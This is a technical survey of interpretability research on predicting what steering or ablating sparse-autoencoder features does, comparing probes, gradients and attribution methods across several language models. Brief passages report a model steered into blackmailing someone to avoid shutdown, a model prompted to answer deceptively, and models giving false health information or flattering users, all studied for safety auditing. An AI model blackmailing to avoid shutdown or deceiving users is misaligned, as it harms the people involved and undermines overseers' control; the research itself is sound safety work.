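Attribution patching uses gradients to choose its shortlist, but many researchers instead rank SAE features by how closely they vary with some behaviour. In a preprint from October 2026, Guo and colleagues examine how well such rankings predict the effects of steering or ablating the top features. They prove that an association alone can place no constraint on the effect, derive an exact formula for the error in one common prediction, and measure that error in four language models.

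### Information that a network encodes but does not use

This problem arose with linear probes before SAEs. If a probe can predict a property of a text from a layer's activations, the layer encodes that property, but later layers may not use it.

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by removing information about that property from its activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) applied it to BERT, which predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and removed the probe's directions from the activations. They repeated this with new probes on what was left until no linear probe did clearly better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

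| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT's last layer clearly needs part-of-speech information to predict words. A probe can also detect the start of a phrase well (guessing the most common label would score 59 per cent), but removing this information does not make BERT's predictions worse. The last row is harder to interpret because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations destroys nearly everything, and removing 738 at random does almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important, but the five-point gap between the two removals is weak evidence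 for that.

Across six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only about 0.09 with the damage from removing each property. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, and the experiment covers only the last layer, so phrase boundaries may matter earlier in the network. They seemed to matter slightly when the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training. Removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for random removal.

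The result depends on removing the right amount of information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared three removal methods and found that mean projection and LEACE removed the target information more precisely than the original method. Removing too little is also a problem. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that in pretrained models the information survived the deletion of a few directions, so a small drop in performance after such a deletion doesn't show that the model can do without the information.

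### Data on a line cannot fix the slope off the line

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a property by intervening on the network, because recorded data alone may not be enough to tell. An example with only two inputs can show this.

Suppose x1 and x2 are equal on every recorded input, so that all the data lie on a diagonal line. The output equals x1 on all of them. This fits the function f = x1, but it also fits

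f = x1 + t(x2 - x1)

for any number t, because the second term is zero on the line. Every function in this family gives the same correlations, regression slopes and significance tests. But raising x2 by 1 while holding x1 fixed moves the input off the line and changes the output by t, which could be 0, 100 or -100. More data from the same line would not narrow this down.

Guo and colleagues prove the general version. The differences between recorded activations span a subspace of activation space. If an intervention's average edit (the average change it makes to the activations) has any component outside that subspace, the recorded data are compatible with every possible first-order effect, positive or negative, and with every possible finite effect.

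The proof assumes that admissible functions are smooth and that adding any linear function to an admissible function gives another admissible function. It relies mainly on the second condition, which allows us to add t(x2 - x1) for any t. Limiting how sharply the function can bend would not restrict t, since a linear function adds no bend. Knowing that the output ignores x2 would force t to be 0.

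With access to a trained network, we no longer have to consider a whole family of functions, because the weights determine the function exactly. A backward pass computes the slope in every direction at a recorded input, including directions off the line. Running the network on an edited activation can also measure these slopes, along with the effect of a finite change.

The proof has less force for large datasets. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, each group of comparable test prompts had at most eleven prompts, so its activations spanned at most ten directions out of thousands. About 99.9 per cent of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside that span, largely because the groups were so small. A large and varied set of prompts could span every direction. The slopes would then no longer be undetermined, although estimating them from recorded values would still be hard.

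*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many steering vectors can have the same first-order effect, because adding a direction to which the output doesn't respond leaves that effect unchanged. This ambiguity differs from the one in the proof by Guo and colleagues, where the edit is known but its effect is ambiguous.

### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

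A ranking doesn't predict how much the output will change, but a regression does. Guo and colleagues regress the output on a feature's activation and multiply the slope by the average edit. They call the result the probe-implied change and compare it with the average first-order effect, which is the gradient multiplied by the edit on each input and then averaged. The difference between the two is exactly

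probe-implied change - average first-order effect = Stein residual + omitted-variable term - edit-gradient covariance.

Four vectors, each with one entry per input, are enough to derive it:

- u is the average edit.
- v is the change that usually accompanies it in the data. If the edit raises the probed input by 1, v lists how much every input tends to rise when that input is higher by 1.
- b contains the slopes from regressing the output on all the inputs together.
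- g is the average gradient.

The probe-implied change equals v·b, since a regression on one input also picks up the effects of whatever varies with it. The average first-order effect equals u·g plus the covariance between the edit and the gradient. Subtracting the second from the first, then adding and subtracting v·g, gives

v·(b - g) + (v - u)·g - covariance,

which are the three terms in order.

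The Stein residual, v·(b - g), is the error from using regression slopes b in place of average gradients g for an edit v. It is zero for linear functions and, by Stein's lemma, for Gaussian inputs. For f = x³ with x equal to -1 or 1, the regression slope is 1 but the gradient is 3 at both points, so the residual for a unit edit is -2.

The omitted-variable term, (v - u)·g, is the error from including the effects of changes that accompany the edited feature in the data but that the edit itself doesn't make. With the correlated Gaussian inputs used earlier, a probe on x2 predicts that raising x2 by 1 will raise T = ReLU(x1 - 1) by 0.127, because x1 tends to rise with x2 in the data. But the intervention doesn't change x1, so its true effect on T is zero and the full 0.127 is omitted-variable error.

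Steering makes the same edit on every input, so the covariance between the edit and the gradient is zero. Ablation makes a larger edit where the feature is more active, and the network may also be more sensitive there. Multiplying the average edit by the average gradient leaves out any such covariance.

### A case where the probe is right and the gradient is wrong

For the sparse input from earlier, where x1 is 2 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest, regressing T on x1 gives a slope of 0.5, while the average gradient is 0.1. Ablating x1 to zero changes it by 0.1 × (-2) = -0.2 on average, so the probe-implied change is 0.5 × (-0.2) = -0.1.

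The gradient is 1 at x1 = 2, so the first-order estimate is -2 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the others, an average of -0.2. This gives the three terms:

- The Stein residual is -0.2 × (0.5 - 0.1) = -0.08.
- The omitted-variable term is 0, because there is only one input.
- The edit-gradient covariance is -0.2 - (-0.2 × 0.1) = -0.18.

As the identity requires, -0.08 + 0 + 0.18 equals 0.1, the difference between -0.1 and -0.2.

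The ablation lowers T from 1 to 0 on a tenth of inputs, a mean effect of -0.1. The probe predicts this effect exactly, and the gradient overstates it by a factor of two. The probe is exact because the ablation moves x1 from 2 to 0, the only two values in the data, and the regression line passes through T at both. The gradient at x1 = 2 overstates the effect because extrapolating from it treats T as falling until x1 reaches 0, but T stops falling once x1 reaches 1.

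Other interventions on the same feature give different winners.

| Intervention | Probe-implied change | Average first-order effect | True mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate to zero | -0.1 | -0.2 | -0.1 |
| Lower x1 by a tenth | -0.01 | -0.02 | -0.02 |
| Add 0.1 to every input | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Add 2 to every input | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The gradient is exact for the two small edits, and the probe is closer for the two large ones. But the probe's success depends on x1 being the input that affects T. If another input always equalled x1 but had no effect on T, a probe on that input would also predict -0.1 for ablating it, even though the true effect would be zero. The identity measures how much the probe and the gradient disagree, so it can't show which is closer to the finite effect.

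### The size of the gap in four language models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks used short prompts with a known answer, such as naming a country's capital, giving the opposite of a word or adding two numbers. The target was the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task.

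Features were selected on 7,063 prompts, and their effects were measured on 1,755 others. Most of the estimates come from comparing prompts only within a stratum, a group with the same task, answer and length. When prompts were pooled across a whole task instead, differences in answer and length accounted for most of the typical probe coefficient.

The main selection method was FDFI, a feature-importance method that allows for dependence between features. It gave 756 usable feature-task pairs, including 457 from Gemma-2-9B and only 23 from Llama-3.1-8B. For steering at the final word of the prompt, the first-order effect was typically 3 to 5 per cent of the size of the probe's coefficient.

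Some of that gap could be noise, since a slope estimated from few prompts can be large by chance. But in simulations where the probe and the gradient agreed, noise produced typical ratios of only 7 to 23 per cent, so the observed gap is too large to be noise alone. The evidence on individual features is weaker. Tests detected a nonzero gap for 227 of the 756 pairs, and the two measures disagreed in sign no more often than expected from noise.

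Guo and colleagues then steered along the 380 feature directions with the largest probe coefficients, using steps of a quarter of a standard deviation. In all 380 cases, the gradient had the same sign as the measured response and was closer to it than the coefficient was. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. But these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a per cent, and a correctly computed gradient is almost certain to match the response to such a small step. The result is therefore better evidence against the coefficient than for using the gradient at practical step sizes.

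They also steered the FDFI-selected features by multiples of each feature's largest observed activation. At one such multiple, the gradient had the right sign for 95 to 98 per cent of features, depending on the model, but was off by more than half its own size for 4 to 24 per cent. At five times the largest activation, that share rose to 65 to 74 per cent. The gradient was still closer than the coefficient for nearly all features, but the coefficient predicted the effects very poorly, so this comparison doesn't show that the gradient was accurate.

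Their method of measuring the response also favours the gradient. They steered by equal amounts in both directions, subtracted one output from the other and divided by the total distance, which cancels error due to curvature. For a² at a = 1, steps of 1 in each direction give outputs of 4 and 0, so the result is (4 - 0)/2 = 2. This equals the gradient, although the output actually changes by 3 for the step up and -1 for the step down. Someone who plans to steer in one direction should measure that direction separately.

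### Predicting the effect of an ablation

The single-feature ablations are a stronger test, because each one changes the activation along a single direction by a realistic amount. For every prompt, Guo and colleagues compared the measured effect of setting a feature to zero with the effects predicted by the gradient and the probe. They did not change the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

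| Model | Right sign: gradient | Right sign: probe | Average error: gradient | Average error: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe got the sign right 17 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing, but much of this gap comes from the scoring. The table leaves out ablations with no effect and counts a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe used only the activation at the final word, so it predicted zero whenever the feature was inactive there, as many SAE features usually are. The ablation could still have an effect in those cases because it removed the feature almost everywhere in the prompt.

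In 331 of the 756 pairs, both predictions were large enough to count. The probe had the same sign as the first-order effect in 217 of those 331 pairs, or 66 per cent. That is better than chance, but still a poor guide to whether removing a feature will help or harm the correct answer.

Probes that averaged over all positions nearly always gave a nonzero prediction, but they still greatly overstated the first-order effect and disagreed with its sign for 16 to 54 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. Failing to read a position is therefore only one cause of the errors. These features seem rarely to meet the favourable conditions of the sparse T example, which has a single input, two possible values and a probe that covers the whole edit.

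The gradient also has limits on this test. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma models, where the sign of a prediction is more reliable than its size.

The prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" shows how the rankings differ. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first for this task raises the probability to 0.353. Ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, although the edit is only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 in standardized log-probability, close to the measured 0.015 and 0.201.

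Guo and colleagues describe this example as post hoc. They selected only cases where the features chosen by gradient had the larger effect, and only one combination of model and task qualified. The example illustrates the distinction but provides no evidence of how common it is.

Even when the gradient accurately predicts the effects of ablating single features, it can mispredict the effect of ablating a group. On a second prompt from the same task, about Italy's most widely spoken language, ablating ten features together lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.142 for the set chosen by FDFI and by 0.066 for the set chosen by gradient. The summed gradient predictions were increases of 0.176 and 0.316, respectively.

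### Choosing which features to change

For someone building a shortlist, the order of the features matters more than the size of each prediction. FDFI selected at least two candidate features in 28 combinations of model and task. For each combination, Guo and colleagues checked which ranking put the feature with the largest steering response first. Random choice would pick that feature in about 3.3 of the 28.

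| Ranked by | Step of one standard deviation | One maximum activation | Five maximum activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| FDFI statistic | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Probe coefficient | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The associations did no better than chance at any step size, and the gradient's advantage largely disappeared at the largest step. The gradients and responses came from the same prompts, so this comparison doesn't test whether the ranking holds for new prompts.

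In a second comparison, each method chose up to ten features per task, and the researchers ablated the whole set on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the difference between class means in 24 combinations, and than sets chosen by FDFI in 23. However, FDFI's sets had larger effects on average in Gemma-2-2B, and the confidence interval for the overall difference between gradient and FDFI included zero. FDFI may therefore be about as good as gradient for choosing sets of features, although it did poorly at picking the single strongest feature.

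The way the researchers chose the feature sets also favours the gradient in this comparison. They chose the gradient's set to maximise the absolute value of its summed effect, so its features should all push the answer in the same direction. The other methods ranked features by strength of association regardless of direction, so effects within those sets can cancel. A fairer test would choose every set for a common direction, or compare the average size of the features' separate effects.

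The experiments covered four SAEs and used short prompts that mostly tested facts, words and arithmetic. Most estimates used strata of three to eleven prompts. The probes were all linear least-squares regressions, most of them on one feature at one position. These results may not carry over to probes that combine many features, or to behaviour that develops over a long answer.

### Evidence from other probes and directions

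In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of probe, a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each decoder direction aligned with the probe, and separately by the average absolute gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. They then ablated sets of 16 features.

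| Features ablated | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's reading more than the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. The weak result for features with the largest gradients doesn't necessarily contradict Guo and colleagues, because Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by gradient alone, while the first-order effect multiplies the gradient by the feature's activation. Ablating a feature whose activation is already close to zero does almost nothing, however large its gradient.

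The most effective set of features was chosen without gradients, using each feature's alignment with the probe's direction and how strongly it fired. Both measures come from the probe, the SAE and recorded activations. Associations can therefore find features that affect the model's answers. The probe's direction was a good starting point in this case, because removing it entirely flipped 18.1 per cent of answers. These results cover one task at one layer of one model, and in a closer check of the shared features, nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False".

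Other directions learned from labels also have effects. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a direction trained on 200 questions had an effect of 9.1 percentage points on the remaining questions. A random direction and an orthogonal one each had an effect of less than 1 point, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain the result.

A statistically significant association between a direction and a model's behavior isn't enough to expect that ablating the direction will change the behavior. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports the results of ablating three directions used to predict when a model will flip its answer. Ablating the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although the first predicted flips clearly better than chance. Ablating a direction with a score of 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage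 points. Three cases are too few to establish a threshold, and the directions may differ in more than probe quality.

The choice of direction also matters, even when the labelled data are the same. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions in three language models, from a discriminant, which separates two classes by adjusting for the variation within them, to the plain difference between the two class means. It compared steering effects at a fixed amount of disruption to unrelated text, so that no direction could appear more effective just by changing the model more.

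In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. In the distinction between filters and patterns, the discriminant is a filter and the mean difference is its matching pattern. An edit along that pattern changes the activations in the way they usually change together in the data. With this edit, v equals u for the discriminant probe, and the omitted-variable term is zero. The mean difference can be computed from recorded activations alone, but measuring how strongly it steers a model still requires a gradient or an intervention.

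## Predicting what a language-model feature will do when changed

Searching an SAE for a concept such as "green" often turns up several features with almost the same description. Steering or ablating each one on many prompts would show which ones affect the model's output, but some SAEs have millions of features, so researchers want to narrow the choice first.

Researchers usually describe a feature using two kinds of evidence. The first is its top activating examples, which are the passages where it activates most strongly. The second is the logit lens, which multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find the words whose logits the feature would raise if no later layer responded to it.

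This evidence doesn't show how reliably the feature fires on the kind of text it seems to detect, or how changing the feature affects the output. A feature might fire only on text about watermelons but miss half of that text, and removing it might not make the model less likely to write "watermelon".

### How reliably a feature fires

Top activating examples show where a feature fired, but not where it should have fired and didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, look for these misses using new text. Their "sensitivity" has nothing to do with gradients, so detection reliability is a clearer name for it. They measure it in four steps:

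1. Collect 15 short passages on which the feature fires, including the ten on which it fires most strongly.
2. Show these passages to a language model and ask for ten new ones of the same kind.
3. Run the new passages through the original model and the SAE.
4. Calculate the share of new passages on which the feature fires.

The language model receives only the passages, without a description of the feature. A bad description would lead it to write the wrong kind of text, and the feature would get a low score as a result.

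Tian and colleagues applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 had a reliability of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had a reliability of 0.2 or less. Each reliability score comes from only ten passages, so a feature that fires on 80 per cent of all matching texts would score 0.5 or less about 3 per cent of the time. Chance may therefore explain some of the 82 low scores, but almost none of the 23 lowest.

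The low scores could also mean that the new passages were poor imitations. To check, people compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with real examples for that feature, without knowing which passages were generated. They rated 79 per cent of the generated passages indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83 per cent for real text that did activate the feature.

These figures cover only about a fifth of the features sampled. Tian and colleagues left out features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples, and features that often stopped firing on examples shortened to about 20 tokens. They note that this selection may favour simpler features, so the share of unreliable features in the whole SAE could be quite different.

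Feature absorption is one known cause of misses. A general "math" feature may fail to activate on a text about algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature activates instead. Wider SAEs have more room for specific features, which may help explain why Tian and colleagues found lower average reliability in them.

Ablating a feature has no effect on inputs where it is already inactive, so an ablation can show less when the feature is unreliable. If ablating an unreliable "harmful request" feature changes little, the model may still be using information about harmful requests that other features carry. Steering doesn't have this limit, because it adds the feature's decoder direction whether or not the feature is active.

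### Input features and output features

A feature can also activate reliably on a concept without making the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the words that the logit lens ranks highest. The input score measures how well those words match the text that activates the feature. The output score measures how well those words match what the model writes when the feature is changed.

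Features with high output scores were much better for steering than those with high input scores, even when the latter seemed relevant to the concept. The experiments cover single features in the residual streams of Gemma 2 models, so they don't show how features act in combination.

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They scored each SAE on how well a language model could describe its features and how well those features steered the model's output. The two scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.298, which means that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs. This is weak evidence about how to choose between two features in the same SAE, because each score is an average over many features.

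Wang and colleagues choose individual features by amplifying each one and measuring how much the average log-probability of the most likely next words changes. This method raised the average steering score by 53 per cent compared with choosing features by their output scores. When SAEs were judged only on the selected features, their interpretability no longer correlated with how well they steered the model.

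Both selection methods require running the model with the feature changed, so they use small interventions to predict the results of larger ones. Guo and colleagues found that a feature's association with a behaviour poorly predicted its effect. Similarly, selecting features from recorded activations alone worked less well in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026). That paper also reports that features whose directions closely match a probe's tend to steer about equally well, and suggests adding them to the features with the highest statistical scores.

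### Two "green" features

*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, Anthropic note, May 2026) describes two features that look alike but have different effects. Both fire on the same word of the prompt "What is the color of grass?", and both have top activating examples and logit-lens words about green. Suppressing one changes the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other leaves it unchanged.

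The feature that changes the answer feeds into later features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green", while the other feeds into features for hexadecimal colour codes. Suppressing this other feature does change the answer to "What is the hex value of green?", from 00FF00, the code for green, to 0000FF, the code for blue.

These features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability series, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and adds to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and later ones. Researchers can therefore calculate a virtual weight, which measures how strongly one feature feeds directly into another.

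A large virtual weight doesn't guarantee a large effect on ordinary text. Another article in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights go unused across millions of tokens because the features they connect never fire together. Goel and colleagues therefore use a score called TWERA, which adjusts each virtual weight for how the two features fire together. Suppose a feature has a virtual weight of 3 to one later feature and 1 to another, but only ever fires together with the second. After the adjustment, only the second connection counts.

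Joint statistics improve a causal prediction here because they are combined with information about the network's connections. Co-activation alone would be as open to confounding as correlation. The virtual weight shows that a direct connection exists, and co-activation shows whether the model uses it on real text.

To test whether this helps, Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to change the answer, varying the information it received. A normalised rank of 0 means it always put the correct feature first, 1 means it always put it last, and random guessing would average 0.5.

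| Information about each feature | Normalised rank of the correct feature |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and logit-lens words | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.381 would move the correct feature from an average position of 2.4 to 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing. With so few groups, this improvement could be due to chance. If the groups count equally, moving the correct feature from last to first in one group would improve the average by 0.1, which is more than the 0.076 difference. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

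They also used downstream connections to choose among features related to "desperation" in Claude Haiku 4.5. The test scenario let the model avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, which it normally refuses to do. Only one candidate connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Steering with that candidate made the model blackmail the person, and steering with the others didn't. This is a useful example of how someone might use the method in a safety audit, but it is only one case.

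### Weighting activations by gradients

Virtual weights describe general connections between features. A gradient measures how the output on a particular prompt responds to a small change in a feature, through every downstream path. To estimate the effect of removing the feature, we multiply this gradient by the feature's activation. This is gradient times input with a baseline of zero.

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this method GradSAE in *Beyond Input Activations*. They tested it on questions about short passages that Gemma 2 9B Instruct had answered correctly. For each question, they set the top-ranked features to zero and checked whether the answer still matched exactly.

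| Features removed | Correct after removing the most active | Correct after removing those ranked by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

Removing the lowest-ranked features instead left at least 98 per cent of answers correct. The ranking therefore identifies features that the model needs for a given answer. But the ranking was computed from the same answer that the test measured, so the result doesn't show that these features would matter for a new question.

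The advantage was much smaller for steering. Shu and colleagues replaced the top features for one question with those for another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer the second question instead. It did at most 8.0 per cent of the time with GradSAE, compared with 4.6 per cent when they chose features by activation. Knowing which features support an answer was therefore of little help in producing a different one.

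Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, applied a similar idea at OpenAI to find features behind unwanted behaviour. They call SAE features latents, and estimate each one's effect as

δ = -(g · d)((a - ā) · d),

where d is the feature's decoder direction, a is the activation vector at one token of the prompt and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g is that of the loss, which is low when the model gives a completion a high probability. The result estimates how much the loss would rise if we reset the activation along d to its average, so a large positive δ means that the feature supports the completion.

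Suppose raising one feature by one unit lowers the loss by 0.2, and the activation along its direction is 3 above average. Its attribution is the product, 0.6. A second feature lowers the loss by 1 per unit but is only 0.1 above average, so its attribution is 0.1, even though it would come first in a ranking by gradient alone. Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that the gradient can be used to find features that could produce a completion, while attribution can be used to find features that did help to produce it. Attribution is a first-order estimate, so it is poor if the gradient changes much between a and ā.

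The formula ignores the SAE's encoder and uses the projection of the whole activation vector onto the feature's direction d. This simplifies the calculation, but it can attribute to a feature some of the effects of other features whose directions overlap with its own.

In one experiment, researchers used a model trained to give false health information, which had also become misaligned in other ways. They sampled 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions to the same prompts, and picked the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the two. For comparison, they picked the 100 features whose activations differed most between this model and an aligned one. When they steered with each feature, more of those chosen by attribution than by activation moved the models towards or away from misalignment. The same was true in a second experiment, with 148 pairs of completions in which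 a model did or didn't inappropriately validate a user's beliefs.

The results support using attribution to make a shortlist, though it is somewhat unclear why attribution did better. The attribution set came from comparing completions by one model, while the activation set came from comparing two models, so the sets differed in more than the use of gradients.

One feature ranked first by attribution in both experiments and was the strongest for steering towards both kinds of bad behaviour. It fired most on long political arguments, but steering with it made the model's writing provocative and aggressive. A description based only on the text that activated the feature would have left out much of this effect.

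### Whether the effect stays the same across prompts

Changing a feature may affect the output differently on different prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to measure how consistent these effects are.

They replace the activation vector with its SAE reconstruction and record the logits for every word in the vocabulary. Then they remove one feature from the reconstruction, run the rest of the model again and subtract the first set of logits from the second. Because both runs use the reconstruction, the difference doesn't include the SAE's reconstruction errors. They repeat this in up to 64 contexts where the feature is active, which gives a list of logit changes for each feature.

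Removing the feature always changes the reconstruction along the same line, the feature's decoder direction, so any differences in the direction of the logit changes must arise downstream. Hoang and colleagues measure these differences by calculating the average cosine similarity between pairs of logit changes. The average is 1 if all the changes point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated.

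The average can also be low when the logit changes follow a simple pattern. For example, opposite changes can cancel, as they do for V = |x1|. FEGA therefore also checks whether the changes lie on one line with opposite signs, cluster around several directions or stay within a few dimensions.

Hoang and colleagues applied FEGA to two groups of features from three kinds of SAE trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Value-like features help the model recall facts, in this case the country a city is in. Pointer-like features are active in tasks where the answer depends on the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier or applying an invented rule. The pointer-like group also includes features from a translation task, which combines recall with dependence on the prompt.

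| Pattern of logit changes | Pointer-like features | Value-like features |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 25 |
| Opposite signs on one line, or several directions | 0 | 26 |
| A pattern in a few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| No clear pattern | 233 | 8,549 |
| Total analysed | 239 | 10,632 |

The totals combine the three SAEs, and features that recur in several tasks count more than once. About 19 per cent of the value-like features had a pattern in a few dimensions, compared with about 1 per cent of the pointer-like ones. A single consistent direction was rare in both groups.

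Features can influence the output without having a consistent direction. In one of the SAEs, removing 20 pointer-like features together cut accuracy on the invented-rule task from 100 to 17.9 per cent. Removing 20 other features that were about as active left it at 92.1 per cent on average.

The inconsistency also depends on measuring effects as changes to particular words. Suppose removing a copying feature lowers the logit of "apple" by 1 when the model should copy "apple", and the logit of "car" by 1 when it should copy "car". The two changes have a cosine similarity of 0, so FEGA counts them as unrelated. But if we measure the change in the correct word's logit, the effect is -1 both times, which is easy to predict. FEGA shows that steering along a fixed direction is unlikely to promote one fixed set of words, but a feature's effects may still follow a simple rule even when they are diffuse.

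Some of the value-like features may play only a small role in recalling countries. The selection procedure picked 12,900 features from one SAE, about a fifth of its total, and FEGA gives very small logit changes the same weight as large ones. The results could therefore understate how consistent the most important features are.

### Forecasting strength and side effects

Steering one feature can also disturb others. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tests whether a feature's properties can be used to predict these side effects. Duan steered 300 features in each of four language models and measured two outcomes. Stability is how closely the logit changes in different contexts line up with their average. Collateral is the number of later features that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits.

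The predictors included how close a feature's decoder direction is to others (its crowding), how often it fires together with other features, and the size of its direct effect on the logits, as measured by the logit lens. In held-out tests, a regression on these predictors ranked features better than using only how often or how strongly each feature fired. Its rankings had correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 for a version of stability that counts opposite effects as inconsistent, and 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of later features disturbed.

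The best single predictor of collateral was crowding in GPT-2 small, with a correlation of 0.47, and the direct effect on the logits in Llama-3.1-8B. Duan then used the forecasts to choose "clean" and "messy" groups of new features and steered both groups on new text.

| Model | Stability (clean, messy) | Collateral (clean, messy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610, 0.538 | 3.49, 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879, 0.803 | 0.68, 0.71 (not significant) |
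| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174, 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433, 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220, 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209, 0.281 |

Forecasting therefore helped with both outcomes in GPT-2 small, but with only one in each of the other models. The clearest result in a larger model was 26 per cent lower collateral in Llama-3.1-8B. Each group had 25 to 32 features, and the main tests used a single steering strength. In GPT-2 small, doubling that strength weakened the advantage on collateral.

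*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measures how hard a feature must be pushed to change a model's behaviour, using the smallest steering coefficient that raises the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Crowded features tended to need smaller coefficients. The rank correlation between crowding and this coefficient was -0.55 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B, but only about -0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it disappeared in a late layer of Gemma-2-2B.

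Crowding could lower the required coefficient because steering one feature also steers others with similar directions. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 4 units along one adds 2 along the other. This helps when the neighbours also promote refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easy-to-steer features were about three times as aligned with refusal as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features.

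Crowding ranked the features but barely predicted the coefficient itself, with a regression explaining at most 7 per cent of the variation. Khan and colleagues had also excluded features that didn't change the output when set to a fixed value. Crowding therefore predicted how hard to push features already known to affect the output, which doesn't show that it can find such features.

### Effects that change with size and combination

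A forecast that is accurate at one steering strength can fail at another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026), a feature in Qwen3-1.7B fires when the model explains that, as an AI, it has no feelings or opinions. Increasing the feature moderately makes the model write like a contemplative philosopher rather than produce more of these disclaimers, although only a minority of the samples are fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappear.

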